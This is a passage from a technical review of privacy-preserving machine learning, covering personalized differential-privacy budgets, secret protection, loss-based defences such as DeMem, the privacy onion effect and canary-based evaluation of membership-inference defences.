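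Asiaee and colleagues tested REPS on 6,000 simulated records, 2% of them deliberately unusual. They ran a membership inference attack on the most outlying tenth of the records and measured its advantage, which is twice the area under the ROC curve, minus 1. "Usefulness" in the table is the area under the ROC curve of a classifier trained on the artificial records and tested on real ones.

| Method, at a total budget of 4 | Attack advantage on outlying records | Usefulness |
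|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 0.760 | 0.734 |
| REPS | 0.728 | 0.720 |
| The same weights, assigned at random | 0.752 | 0.724 |
| Removing the highest-scoring records | 0.720 | 0.690 |

REPS reduced the advantage more than random weights did, so targeting mattered, but the reduction was small. Removing the highest-scoring records gave slightly better protection but much less useful data. Results on real data were mixed, and at a budget of 1, the advantage on the Adult census data rose from 0.650 to 0.664. Asiaee and colleagues also chose how steeply the weights fall by testing options on private data, and did not count this testing in the budget.

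The attack figures are doubtful. A budget of 1 limits the average advantage of any membership inference attack to about 0.46, by the same formula that limits memorization scores, but the reported advantage on the simulated outliers at that budget was 0.708 with uniform weights and 0.690 with REPS. Something other than leakage from the artificial data must have helped the attack. A likely cause is its reference set of known non-members, which came from the test records. If the same records served as the non-members in the evaluation, the attack could partly identify them directly. The formal limits do not depend on this experiment, but the experiment gives little idea of how much REPS helps in practice.

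### Protecting marked secrets

Ganesh and colleagues let the developer decide what needs protection. Their example is a trading company that trains a code-completion model on its own software. The company wants its employees to use the model but does not want it to reveal one team's trading algorithms to another. It marks the secrets in its code and lists the files that contain each one.

The guarantee, called secret protection, limits an attacker's chance of reconstructing each secret. If an attacker had at most a $p_j$ chance of guessing secret $j$ before seeing the model, the chance afterwards is at most $r_j$. The company can choose a different $r_j$ for each secret. The guarantee is narrower than differential privacy because it treats the existence of the secrets, and the list of files containing them, as public. For example, an employee may learn that a secret investment library exists,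 but should not be able to recover its contents.

A secret that appears in many files needs more noise than one that appears once. Ganesh and colleagues therefore limit how often training uses each secret, while keeping as much data as possible. They give each file $i$ a weight $w_i$ by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \text{ contains } j} w_i \le c\,\mu_j \;\text{ for every secret } j, \quad 0 \le w_i \le 1.$$

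The number $\mu_j$ measures how far the attacker's chance may rise from $p_j$ to $r_j$. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, for two coins that land heads with those probabilities. With $p_j = 10^{-10}$, $\mu_j$ is about 0.015 for a less sensitive secret with $r_j = 0.001$ and 0.0027 for a more sensitive one with $r_j = 0.0002$, so files containing the less sensitive secret can have about 5.6 times as much total weight. The developer tunes the constant $c$. A large $c$ keeps every file but requires heavy noise, and a small $c$ discards most of the data.

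The program tends to drop files that contain several secrets. Suppose one file contains secret A, another contains secret B and a third contains both, and the files containing each secret can have a total weight of at most 1. Giving the first two files a weight of 1 each makes a total of 2. Giving the third a weight of 1 uses up both limits for a total of only 1, so the program gives it a weight of 0.

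Training then samples each file with probability proportional to its weight. The developer calculates how much noise each secret needs at those sampling rates and uses the largest amount for all of them.

Real business secrets are unavailable for public research, so Ganesh and colleagues treated 100,000 uncommon words in 1.7 million scientific abstracts as secrets. Each word appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. They fine-tuned a small language model to fill in missing words, with $p_j = 10^{-10}$ and values of $r_j$ drawn at random between 0.0002 and 0.001. Compared with DP-SGD on all the abstracts under the same limits, the linear program reduced the noise about eightfold and the test loss by about 7.5%. Without noise, discarding abstracts raised the loss by only about 0.04. Both noise levels were calculated for a dataset and batches ten times larger than the real ones, so a company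 with only as much data as the experiment used would need more noise.

The limits in this experiment are loose for a large collection of secrets. They average 0.0006, so an attacker could reconstruct up to about 60 of 100,000 secrets on average, though the actual number could be far lower. In a separate experiment, Ganesh and colleagues trained language models on web text and tried to extract passages word for word. A small amount of noise removed most of the successful extractions. The few that remained under heavier noise were mainly predictable text, such as "6789" after "12345".

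Marking secrets protects repeated information that a search for atypical examples could miss. A password copied into 100 files may look typical to a scoring method because many files share it, yet each copy makes the password easier to extract. But the guarantee covers only what the developer has marked, and Ganesh and colleagues think finding the secrets is perhaps the hardest part of using their method. For code, they suggest, but did not test, looking at which libraries import a sensitive one, which teams can access a file and who has edited it.

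## What unequal budgets do to accuracy and to other people's privacy

IDP-SGD protects a person with a strict budget by sampling their data less often or clipping its gradients more tightly, so the model also learns less from that person. Tian and colleagues show that this can make the model less accurate for other people with similar data, even when every group contributes the same number of examples. Unequal budgets can also affect other people's privacy, because IDP-SGD calculates its noise level from everyone's budgets.

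### Less influence for people with strict budgets

In most of their experiments, Boenisch and colleagues assigned budgets at random, so every class had some examples with loose budgets that the network could learn from. Tian and colleagues study data owners whose datasets differ. For instance, a hospital at the centre of an outbreak has more positive cases than a distant one and may want stronger protection for those cases.

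Data owners with looser budgets can have much more influence on the network. In one setting with unequal sampling rates, the rate is 19% for an owner with a budget of 8 and 1.9% for an owner with a budget of 0.6. In a setting with unequal clipping thresholds, the threshold is 3.29 for a budget of 3 and 0.33 for a budget of 0.5. The network then trains roughly as if the owner with the looser budget had ten times as much data.

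Tian and colleagues derive a condition under which training still helps both owners. Owner 1 has the stricter budget, and each owner $n$ has $|D_n|$ examples, a sampling rate $q_n$ and a clipping threshold $C_n$. The angle between the two owners' summed gradients is $\theta$. Under standard assumptions, a small enough step lowers both owners' expected losses if

$$1 + \cos(\theta)\,\frac{q_2\,|D_2|\,C_2}{q_1\,|D_1|\,C_1} > \varsigma,$$

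where $\varsigma$ is a positive number that depends on the task. The fraction compares the largest contributions that the two owners can make to an average step. The cosine is negative when the angle exceeds 90 degrees, which means that a step that helps one owner hurts the other.

Suppose the owners have equal amounts of data, the fraction is 10 and the angle is 100 degrees, so the cosine is about −0.17. For every unit of progress that the strict owner's gradients make on that owner's loss, the other owner's gradients can undo 1.7 units. The left side of the condition reaches zero at about 96 degrees. With equal budgets, it would reach zero only when the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions. Tian and colleagues prove that the strict owner's loss rises on some tasks when the left side is negative, but a negative left side does not guarantee a rise.

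In ordinary training on groups of unequal size, the smaller group's accuracy may similarly drop at first, but it often recovers once the network has fitted the larger group and that group's gradients have shrunk. Private training may use up its privacy budget before this recovery. On MNIST, the drop came about a quarter of the way through training, but on CIFAR-10 the budgets ran out before the drop had ended.

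### More weight for hard examples

Developers cannot fix the imbalance by sampling the strict owners more often or raising their thresholds, because either change would exceed those owners' privacy budgets. INO-SGD, a method by Tian and colleagues, instead reduces the weight of examples the network already handles well, whoever owns them.

1. Sample a batch and clip the gradients, as in IDP-SGD.
2. Rank the examples from the highest loss to the lowest.
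3. Line them up in that order, giving each one a length equal to its clipping threshold.
4. Mark off a tail of fixed length at the low-loss end. The weight is 1 before the tail and falls to 0 along it.
5. Multiply each clipped gradient by the average weight over its length, then sum the gradients and add noise.

Suppose a batch has five examples, each with a threshold of 1, and the weight falls linearly over a tail of length 2. The three examples with the highest losses keep their full weight, and the other two get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

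The gradual decline in weights preserves the privacy guarantee. If a sixth example joins with the lowest loss, it gets a weight of 0.25, and the weights of the two above it rise from 0.25 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. These changes add up to 1, which is the new example's threshold. Keeping only the three highest losses would not work, because a new example at the top would push another out and could change the sum by 2. Discarding a fixed number of the lowest losses is safe with a uniform budget but not with unequal ones, because adding an example with a threshold of 0.33 could bring back one with a threshold of 3.29, even if the new example is itself discarded.

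The table shows overall accuracy in two experiments. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ten owners each held one class and had budgets from 6 to 15. The other experiment used ten classes from CIFAR-100, with a budget of 1 for the owner of the fish images and 5 for the owner of the vehicle images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fish and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| IDP-SGD | 63.4% | 46.4% |
| IDP-SGD after randomly dropping 10% of the data with looser budgets | 62.5% | 43.9% |
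| IDP-SGD after randomly dropping 50% of the data with looser budgets | 56.5% | 40.7% |
| INO-SGD | 66.7% | 48.7% |

In the main comparisons, INO-SGD raised accuracy by roughly 10 points for the owners with the strictest budgets. In experiments with many owners, those with looser budgets sometimes lost a moderate amount of accuracy. The pattern held when Tian and colleagues assigned the classes to owners at random in each run, so it is not simply due to some classes being harder than others. Giving weight to examples with high losses could favour mislabelled ones, but INO-SGD still helped with 10% of the labels changed at random.

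INO-SGD narrows the gap between owners but does not close it. A longer tail narrows it further, but past a certain length it lowers overall accuracy. The privacy guarantee also does not account for the privacy lost by choosing the tail's length and shape through trial runs on private data.

### Strict budgets for exposed examples

If a developer set budgets by exposure, atypical examples and many members of small groups would get the strictest ones. These are often the people who already lose the most accuracy under a uniform budget. If a group makes up 10% of the data and its members are sampled at a tenth of everyone else's rate, the group supplies only about 1% of each batch. The fraction in Tian and colleagues' condition then rises to 90, so even a slight conflict between the two sets of gradients could raise the group's loss.

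A strict budget also limits memorization, which matters most for accuracy on atypical examples. INO-SGD cannot raise this limit because it stays within every budget. It can help a small group of similar examples, since the network can learn from them jointly, but it can do little for an example with no close match in the training data.

Despite these losses, unequal budgets can lower the noise, by an amount that depends on the budget the developer would otherwise have used. Suppose the exposed 10% need a noise multiplier of 4 and the other 90% need 2. With unequal thresholds, the shared multiplier is about 2.1. That is almost half the noise of a strict budget for everyone, but 5% more than a loose budget for everyone. Compared with the loose budget, exposed people get more privacy, but the model is no more accurate.

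For a given number of training steps, IDP-SGD lowers the exposed examples' clipping thresholds or sampling rates in proportion to the noise, so lower noise does not strengthen those examples' own signal. Looser budgets for other people therefore help exposed people only when the other people's gradients also improve the model on the exposed people's examples. Training on common dog breeds can improve a network's accuracy on a rare breed, but the network may do worse on an exception to a common pattern as it learns that pattern better.

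Tian and colleagues assigned budgets by owner or class rather than calculating them from exposure, so their experiments do not show how large the additional loss for atypical examples would be.

### How much accuracy personalization can gain

The benefit also looks smaller when the alternative is a well-chosen single budget. In the averaging problem of Cyffers and Ziani, where each number lies between −½ and ½, a personalized method gives person $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds noise to the weighted average. If person $i$ has budget $\varepsilon_i$, the expected squared error in the worst case is

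$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\left(\max_i \frac{w_i}{\varepsilon_i}\right)^2.$$

The first term comes from the random choice of people and the second from the privacy noise. Giving less weight to people with strict budgets reduces the noise but makes the weights less equal, which increases the first term.

Personalized budgets can be compared with a baseline that drops everyone below a budget cutoff and gives everyone else the same budget. With only two budget levels, personalization can reduce the error to no less than a quarter of the baseline's, or half if one level is public data. Gains near these limits require particular mixtures of data. With 10,000 people at a budget of 0.001 and 12 public records, personalization nearly halves the error, because the two sources are about equally informative. With 120 public records, it lowers the error by only about 9%, because the public records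 alone do almost as well.

Personalization can reduce error more when people have many different budgets. Suppose one person has a budget of 1, two have ½, four have ¼, and so on through ten levels, for a total of 1,023 people. Lowering the baseline's cutoff includes more people but requires more noise for each. These effects nearly cancel, so the baseline's error is never below about 0.5, while personalized weights reduce it to 0.025. This twentyfold gain is somewhat misleading, because always guessing 0 would give an error of at most 0.25. Cyffers and Ziani prove that, with $m$ budget levels and $n$ people, the baseline's error is at most $\min(m^2, (1+\log_2 n)^2)$ times the personalized error.

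These results assume that budgets are unrelated to the data, so dropping people makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Budgets that follow exposure break this assumption by design. Suppose the exposed 10% all have a value of ½ and everyone else has 0, so the true average is 0.05. The baseline estimate would average 0, however much data was used. If personalized weighting gave exposed people a tenth of the usual weight, the estimate would average about 0.005.

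*Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated* (2024) analyses such cases by assuming that an adversary sees the budgets and then chooses the worst possible data for each person. It also analyses a milder case, in which records are shuffled randomly among people. The tests that assigned IDP-SGD's budgets at random resemble the milder case, so their accuracy gains may not carry over to budgets based on exposure.

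### Exposure that depends on other people's budgets

Two people with the same budget can face different risks, because $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe only part of what an algorithm leaks. The table shows two ways to give a record a budget of 1 in a single training step with $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

| Chance that the record enters the batch | Noise relative to the clipping threshold | Best attacker's advantage |
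|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.03 |

A record with a 10% chance of entering the batch leaks more when it enters, but it is usually absent, so an attacker gains less on average. The budget is the same because, with such a small $\delta$, it depends mostly on rare and very revealing outcomes.

Kaiser and colleagues point out that this makes one person's exposure depend on everyone else's choices when IDP-SGD uses unequal sampling rates. If many people choose strict budgets, the algorithm samples them less often. To keep the average batch size unchanged, it samples everyone else more often and adds more noise. Everyone still gets the budget they chose, but the risk to those it samples more often gets closer to that in the riskier row of the table. For examples with a budget of 8 in a typical small training run, Kaiser and colleagues calculate that the best attacker's advantage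 could range from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on the other budgets.

To measure the effect, the researchers randomly gave each example one of two budgets and varied the share with the stricter one. They then used LiRA to compare the model's confidence on each example when it was in the training set and when it was not. As the share of strict budgets grew, the two sets of confidence values moved further apart for both groups, which made it easier to tell whether an example had been in the training set. The trend was statistically significant in nine of ten settings, which included CIFAR-10, medical images and credit records. The effect was about ten times smaller with unequal clipping thresholds than with unequal sampling rates.

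A dishonest developer, or a group of colluding contributors, could use this dependence against someone. Kaiser and colleagues tested the developer case on credit-card records, giving each of 1,000 target records a budget of 32. Lowering all the other budgets from 32 to 4 made 62% of the targets easier to detect. That figure includes every target whose exposure rose, whether or not an attacker could identify it.

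The experiments used $\delta = 10^{-12}$, far below the usual $10^{-5}$, to make the effect easier to detect, so the effect should be smaller in ordinary use.

The people most at risk are those with loose budgets in a dataset where most budgets are strict. Budgets based on exposure would usually do the opposite, giving strict budgets to a few exposed people and loose ones to most others. By Kaiser and colleagues' calculations, an attacker could then gain less against the exposed people than if everyone had the same strict budget.

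As a remedy, Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to each person's guarantee, which limits how far an attacker's error rates can differ from those under ordinary DP-SGD with the same budget for everyone. A limit of 0.05, for example, would let the best attacker's advantage rise by at most 0.10. If unequal sampling rates would exceed the limit, the developer could add public data or switch to unequal clipping thresholds. Switching should have little effect on accuracy, since the two versions of IDP-SGD differed by less than half a point in Boenisch and colleagues' tests.

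### Budgets that reveal the data

If unusual records get strict budgets, a patient's budget can reveal that their record is unusual, and the standard definition of individualized differential privacy does not prevent this. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025) point out in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* that an algorithm could satisfy the definition while publishing everyone's budget, because publishing the budgets does not use the data.

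The noise level can reveal budgets too. Suppose the earlier example, with multipliers of 4 and 2, has 1,000 people. If 100 of them have the strict budget, the shared multiplier is 2.1053, and if 101 do, it is 2.1064. Someone who knew the exact multiplier and 999 of the budgets could work out the last one.

One person's record can also change another person's budget. Suppose a dataset has two similar photographs of a rare bird. Both have low memorization scores, because a model can learn either one from the other. Removing one raises the score of the remaining photograph, which would tighten that photograph's budget and might lower its clipping threshold from 3.29 to 0.33. The sum of the gradients could then change by up to 3.29 from the missing photograph and another 2.96 from the lower threshold, nearly twice the change the noise is supposed to hide.

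Chaudhuri and Courtade propose a definition that protects a person's record and budget together. Under this definition, adding one person, with both a record and a budget $\varepsilon$, to a dataset can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who guesses whether that person took part, and is equally accurate whether they did or not, can be right at most 52% of the time if the person's budget is 0.1, and at most 73% if it is 1.

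This definition avoids the result that Cyffers and Ziani prove, in which everyone is limited to nearly the strictest budget because any record can be replaced with another by way of the record that has that budget. It treats a replacement as one removal and one addition, so the budgets of the removed and added records add up, and going through a third record does not give a tighter bound.

Chaudhuri and Courtade show that the sampling method of Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode satisfies the new definition. Each person's chance of being included in the analysis depends on their own budget, not on anyone else's. If the analysis has a budget of 1, someone with a budget of ½ has about a 38% chance of being included. The developer must choose the analysis's budget before seeing people's budgets, because a choice based on those budgets could reveal them.

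IDP-SGD does not fit this pattern, because adding a person changes the shared noise level and everyone else's sampling rates or thresholds. A developer could instead fix the noise level and the number of steps in advance and calculate each person's sampling rate from their own budget alone. This should also remove the dependence that Kaiser and colleagues found, although the average batch size would vary with the budgets people choose.

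Feldman and Zrnic's filter and REPS also let the data affect how much influence each record has, but their guarantees cover this. INO-SGD takes the budgets as given, so its guarantee covers the weights it calculates from the data but not what the budgets reveal. Memorization scores are harder to use safely, because calculating them requires training thousands of models on everyone's data without privacy. A developer could avoid this by training the scoring models only on similar public data. Each person's budget would then depend on their own record and no one else's.

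## Training methods that target high-risk examples without a formal guarantee

Basing formal budgets on exposure is difficult because the budgets can reveal something about the data. A developer who gives up the formal guarantee can estimate exposure during training and change how the network learns from the most exposed examples. DeMem, which Luo and Li proposed after their binned measurement, takes this approach and reduced leakage in their tests with a small loss of accuracy. However, they measured leakage only as an average over all examples, and their formula gives high-risk examples more weight in training, not less.

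### DeMem's penalty and results

Luo and Li designed DeMem for adversarial training, which makes networks more robust but makes them leak more about their training data. They wanted a more selective method than DP-SGD, which cut accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 81.34% to 38.64% when added to adversarial training.

Memorization scores take a lot of computation, so DeMem uses an example's loss as a proxy. It takes the losses from the training batch, although Luo and Li found that loss correlates less with memorization on training data (0.501) than on test data (0.784). Loss is a better indicator of memorization risk before a network has memorized an example than afterwards.

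Other proxies use measurements from throughout training. Li and colleagues describe one that counts how often a network classifies an example correctly during a single training run. This count had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the share of separately trained networks that classify the example correctly, a measure that requires much more computation. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) uses each example's loss throughout training to identify the most exposed examples.

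For a batch of $N$ examples with losses $\ell_i$ and mean loss $\bar\ell$, DeMem minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ell_i - \bar\ell)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is the variance of the losses in the batch. Luo and Li describe it as a penalty on high-loss examples that makes the network memorize them less.

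They tested DeMem with two kinds of adversarial training. PGD adversarial training alters each training image in small steps that increase the network's error. TRADES also penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the original image and the altered one. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy on altered test images, and leakage is LiRA's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each cell gives the figure without DeMem, then with it.

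| Dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 81.34% to 80.10% | 35.96% to 35.03% | 20.29% to 12.39% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.76% to 80.78% | 44.36% to 42.86% | 12.07% to 8.47% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 50.87% to 50.51% | 15.78% to 15.63% | 67.23% to 64.65% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 49.37% to 49.33% | 18.93% to 16.77% | 52.60% to 47.80% |

The best result was on CIFAR-10 with PGD, where leakage fell by about 40% and robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. LiRA's most confident identifications fell by a larger fraction, with the true positive rate dropping from 6.08% to 1.89% at a false positive rate of 0.001%. That threshold allows no false positives among about 30,000 non-members.

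DeMem helped much less on CIFAR-100, where there was more leakage to prevent. With PGD, LiRA could still identify about 19,400 of roughly 30,000 training images while wrongly flagging only about 30 non-training images. With TRADES, leakage fell by 9% of its original value, but robust accuracy fell by 11%.

### The weight of each example

Luo and Li's formula appears to do the opposite of what they describe. The following derivation is not in their study, but it uses only their published penalty. If the ordinary loss is the average over the batch, the gradient of the total is

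$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 + 2\lambda(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\bigr)\,\nabla \ell_i.$$

The gradient of the mean loss drops out of the penalty because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. The expression in large brackets is the example's weight in the training step, which is 1 in ordinary training. An example with an above-average loss gets a weight above 1, so the step puts more emphasis on reducing its loss.

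Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, a value that Luo and Li used, and the mean loss is 0.5. An example with a loss of 3.0 gets a weight of $1 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 2.0$, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets $1 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.84$. The high-loss example, which DeMem is supposed to stop the network from memorizing, therefore gets more than twice the weight of the low-loss one.

Weights can become negative early in training. A network that assigns equal probability to 100 classes has a loss of about 4.6 on every example. If the mean loss is still 4.6 when the loss on one easy example has fallen to 2.0, that example's weight is −0.04, so the training step slightly undoes what the network has learned about it.

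The ordinary loss in TRADES has an extra term, so the exact weights can differ. The penalty still has the same effect, because it reduces variance by lowering the high losses and raising the low ones.

### Possible reasons for the lower leakage

The derivation is consistent with the measured drop in leakage, since fitting hard examples more strongly need not make them easier to detect. The drop may occur because an example's weight changes during training. Once the network has memorized a hard example and its loss has dropped below the mean, the example's weight falls below 1. Training then pushes the network less toward extreme confidence on that example, and LiRA relies on that confidence. DeMem could therefore speed up memorization at first and limit it later.

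The order in which a network learns examples may also affect how much it memorizes them. *Prune to Protect* (2026), a workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the most vulnerable examples are hard ones that networks fit late in training, and that learning them earlier reduces memorization. A plausible explanation is that later training on other examples weakens the influence of those learned early.

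The method in *Prune to Protect* explicitly gives hard examples more weight. It builds on *InfoBatch* (2023), which speeds up training by skipping some easy examples. According to *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025), InfoBatch skips examples with below-average losses, each with a fixed probability. It gives the remaining easy examples more weight so that the total influence of easy examples stays about the same. With a probability of 50%, for instance, it skips half of them and doubles the weight of the rest. *Prune to Protect* changes this balance by reweighting the hard examples, and reports less vulnerability to membership inference and faster training.

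This approach conflicts with Yu and colleagues' warning that an example with more influence on a model also leaks more. The two could apply to different stages of training, because extra weight increases an example's influence at first but may leave less for the network to learn from it later.

DeMem may also simply reduce overfitting, and a smaller gap between training and test performance usually makes membership harder to infer. Duchi and Namkoong developed a related variance penalty in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) and found that it improved predictions on new data for several classification problems. But DeMem did not improve test accuracy in Luo and Li's experiments, so it could have reduced overfitting only by lowering performance more on the training data than on the test data.

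Two other defences aim for the opposite of DeMem's penalty. One, *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022), deliberately increases the variance of the training losses. It sets a target for the average loss. Whenever a batch's loss falls below the target, it alternates between taking a step that raises the loss and training on softened labels, which spread the probability left over from the correct class evenly across the wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, higher variance in the training losses went with less successful attacks (correlation −0.85).

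*Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also increases the variance, by changing the loss function to give more weight to examples for which the network has high confidence in the correct class. When one version of the new loss is mixed equally with the old loss, an example with 90% confidence gets a weight of about 1.36, and one with 10% confidence gets about 0.56. In one comparison, an attack's advantage fell from 29.67% to 18.40% with no loss of accuracy. This is a 38% reduction, although Liu and colleagues report it as 62%, which is the share that remained.

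Researchers have thus reported less leakage both from methods that favour hard examples and from methods that favour easy ones. The attacks used may partly explain this conflict. An attack that applies one loss threshold to every example works better when members' losses cluster. The spread of losses across examples affects LiRA much less, because LiRA tests each example separately. The correlation that Chen and colleagues found therefore does not show that DeMem should fail against LiRA.

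Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ would test whether DeMem's weights explain its results. With $\lambda = -0.2$, the hard example above would get a weight of 0 and the easy one 1.16. These weights match Luo and Li's description better than those from their formula as written. If leakage fell only with a positive $\lambda$, fitting hard examples more closely would partly explain the drop.

### Removing the most exposed examples

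A method that suppresses high-risk examples may still not protect the dataset as a whole. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested the most extreme form of targeting, deleting the exposed examples. They trained 200,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the LiRA attack to measure how easy each image was to detect. They deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new networks on the remaining 45,000 and repeated the attack.

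At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of the members in the full dataset, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 safer images. Deleting the most exposed images raised the share of safer images it identified to 0.6%, so an image's exposure depends on which other images are in the training set.

Deletion still reduced the total number of images that LiRA could identify. In a network trained on half of the images, LiRA would identify about 375 of about 25,000 training images before the deletion and about 135 of 22,500 afterwards. Without the onion effect, it would have identified about 23 afterwards, so deleting some images made more than 100 others in each network identifiable.

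Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Measurement error was negligible. Scores from two separate sets of 100,000 networks had a correlation of 0.9998.
- The smaller dataset was not the cause. Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- The networks were not using freed capacity to memorize new images. Replacing the deleted images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from CIFAR-100 did not protect the others.
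- Near-duplicates did not explain the effect, which remained after the researchers had removed 5,275 of them.

The best explanation is that an outlier's presence makes similar, less extreme examples harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues studied ten images that became much more exposed after all 5,000 outliers were deleted. The attacker's average advantage on these images rose from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 examples that most influenced each image's exposure raised the advantage by 0.22, compared with 0.08 after a similar deletion for each of ten random images.

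Deleting the outliers 100 at a time over 50 rounds, with new measurements each round, did not help. More than 80% of the deleted images were the same ones deleted before, and the images that remained were about as exposed as before.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. When the researchers removed certain email addresses from the training data and retrained the model, they could extract other addresses that had seemed safe. Adding more personal information also made existing addresses easier to extract.

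These experiments give a strong reason not to delete exposed examples and a weaker reason not to reduce their influence. DeMem deletes nothing, and by the derivation above it increases the influence of hard examples at first. But any method that changes how a network learns from some examples can change the exposure of others, so researchers have to measure leakage again for every example after applying it, which they don't have to do with a uniform privacy budget.

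### Leakage hidden by averages

Most studies of informal defences report leakage averaged over a whole dataset, which can hide leakage about individual people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a contrived defence that reveals whether one particular person was in the data and nothing about anyone else. In a large enough dataset, this defence looks almost perfectly private on average.

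Aerni and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks when they used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 networks to measure LiRA's success on each image separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the average true positive rate was about 4%, but for the most exposed image it was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as a boat on land.

Training 20,000 networks for every defence would be impractical, so Aerni and colleagues used planted examples (canaries) to stand in for the most exposed image. They trained 64 networks per defence, each on 49,500 ordinary images and a random half of 500 canaries, and measured leakage only on the canaries. Images with random wrong labels work well as canaries for most defences, because a network can produce such a label only by memorizing it. Using the 500 most exposed natural images instead would give a rate of 63%,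 well below the worst case.

They also adapted the attack to each defence. HAMP, for example, hides a network's confidence scores by replacing them with random values that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA depends on those scores, so they used an attack based only on whether the network correctly classifies shifted and flipped copies of an image.

The table compares average leakage under LiRA with leakage on canaries under the adapted attack. Both columns give true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

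| Defence | Accuracy | Average leakage | Leakage on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP (hides confidence) | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (keeps training loss high) | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (learns from networks that did not train on the example) | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| SimCLR (learns image features without labels) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo (learns image features without labels) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
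| DFKD (learns from artificial images) | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 88% accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for the highest accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

RelaxLoss and the 91% version of DP-SGD had the same average leakage, but the detection rate for canaries was almost eight times as high with RelaxLoss. DFKD had the second-lowest average leakage in the table but one of the highest detection rates for canaries, even though its final network never trained on a real image.

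DP-SGD achieved these results with almost no formal guarantee. Its privacy budget was above 3,000 in the version with 88% accuracy and above 100 million in the version with 91% accuracy, so Aerni and colleagues treat it as another informal defence. Previous studies had compared their methods with DP-SGD networks below 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues' versions used better training techniques and much less noise.

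DP-SGD lost its advantage at the highest accuracy, leaking more about the canaries at 91.9% than SELENA did at 93.1%. However, this result somewhat understates SELENA's leakage, because its canaries were easy to detect only when the training data also contained a near-duplicate, which happened half the time. When near-duplicates were always present, the attack found 99.7% of the canaries. Based on Feldman's theory, Aerni and colleagues suspect that no method can protect the most exposed examples at such high accuracy without public data.

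The study covers only CIFAR-10, and its canaries, which are planted images with wrong labels, are a harsher test than most people's records would be. But the most vulnerable natural image was almost as exposed as the canaries, so the test does not greatly overstate the risk to that image.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines under which data are anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every individual. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a test result averaged over many records is weak evidence about any one of them. If a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, it would flag about one of 1,000 training records by chance, and a few real leaks might go unnoticed. They want developers to report the smallest leakage that a test can detect.

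### Later defences and a filter inside DP-SGD

Some later work has adopted the stricter tests. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses the same design of 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 networks to compare attacks on RelaxLoss, DP-SGD and undefended training. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) proposes adding protection only to exposed records, but accepts the finding that well-tuned DP-SGD outperforms informal defences.

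Comparing these methods with DP-SGD remains difficult in practice. *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning* (2024) introduces a defence called PAST and also tests it on canaries. Its main comparison uses the most accurate DP-SGD network trained for the paper. That network leaked less than PAST, with an area under the attack's ROC curve of only 0.512, but was much less accurate. The result therefore does not show which method would leak less at equal accuracy.

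*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) responds most directly to the critique. Its method keeps the formal guarantee of DP-SGD and adds a filter that drops outlying examples during training. The filter scores each example using only that example and the current private model, then ranks the scores.

Dropping the highest-ranked examples does not weaken the guarantee. Suppose the filter drops the two highest scores from a dataset with scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, leaving 5 and 3. If someone adds an example with a score of 8, the filter drops 9 and 8 and leaves 7, 5 and 3. The filtered datasets still differ by one example, so the usual privacy calculation applies.

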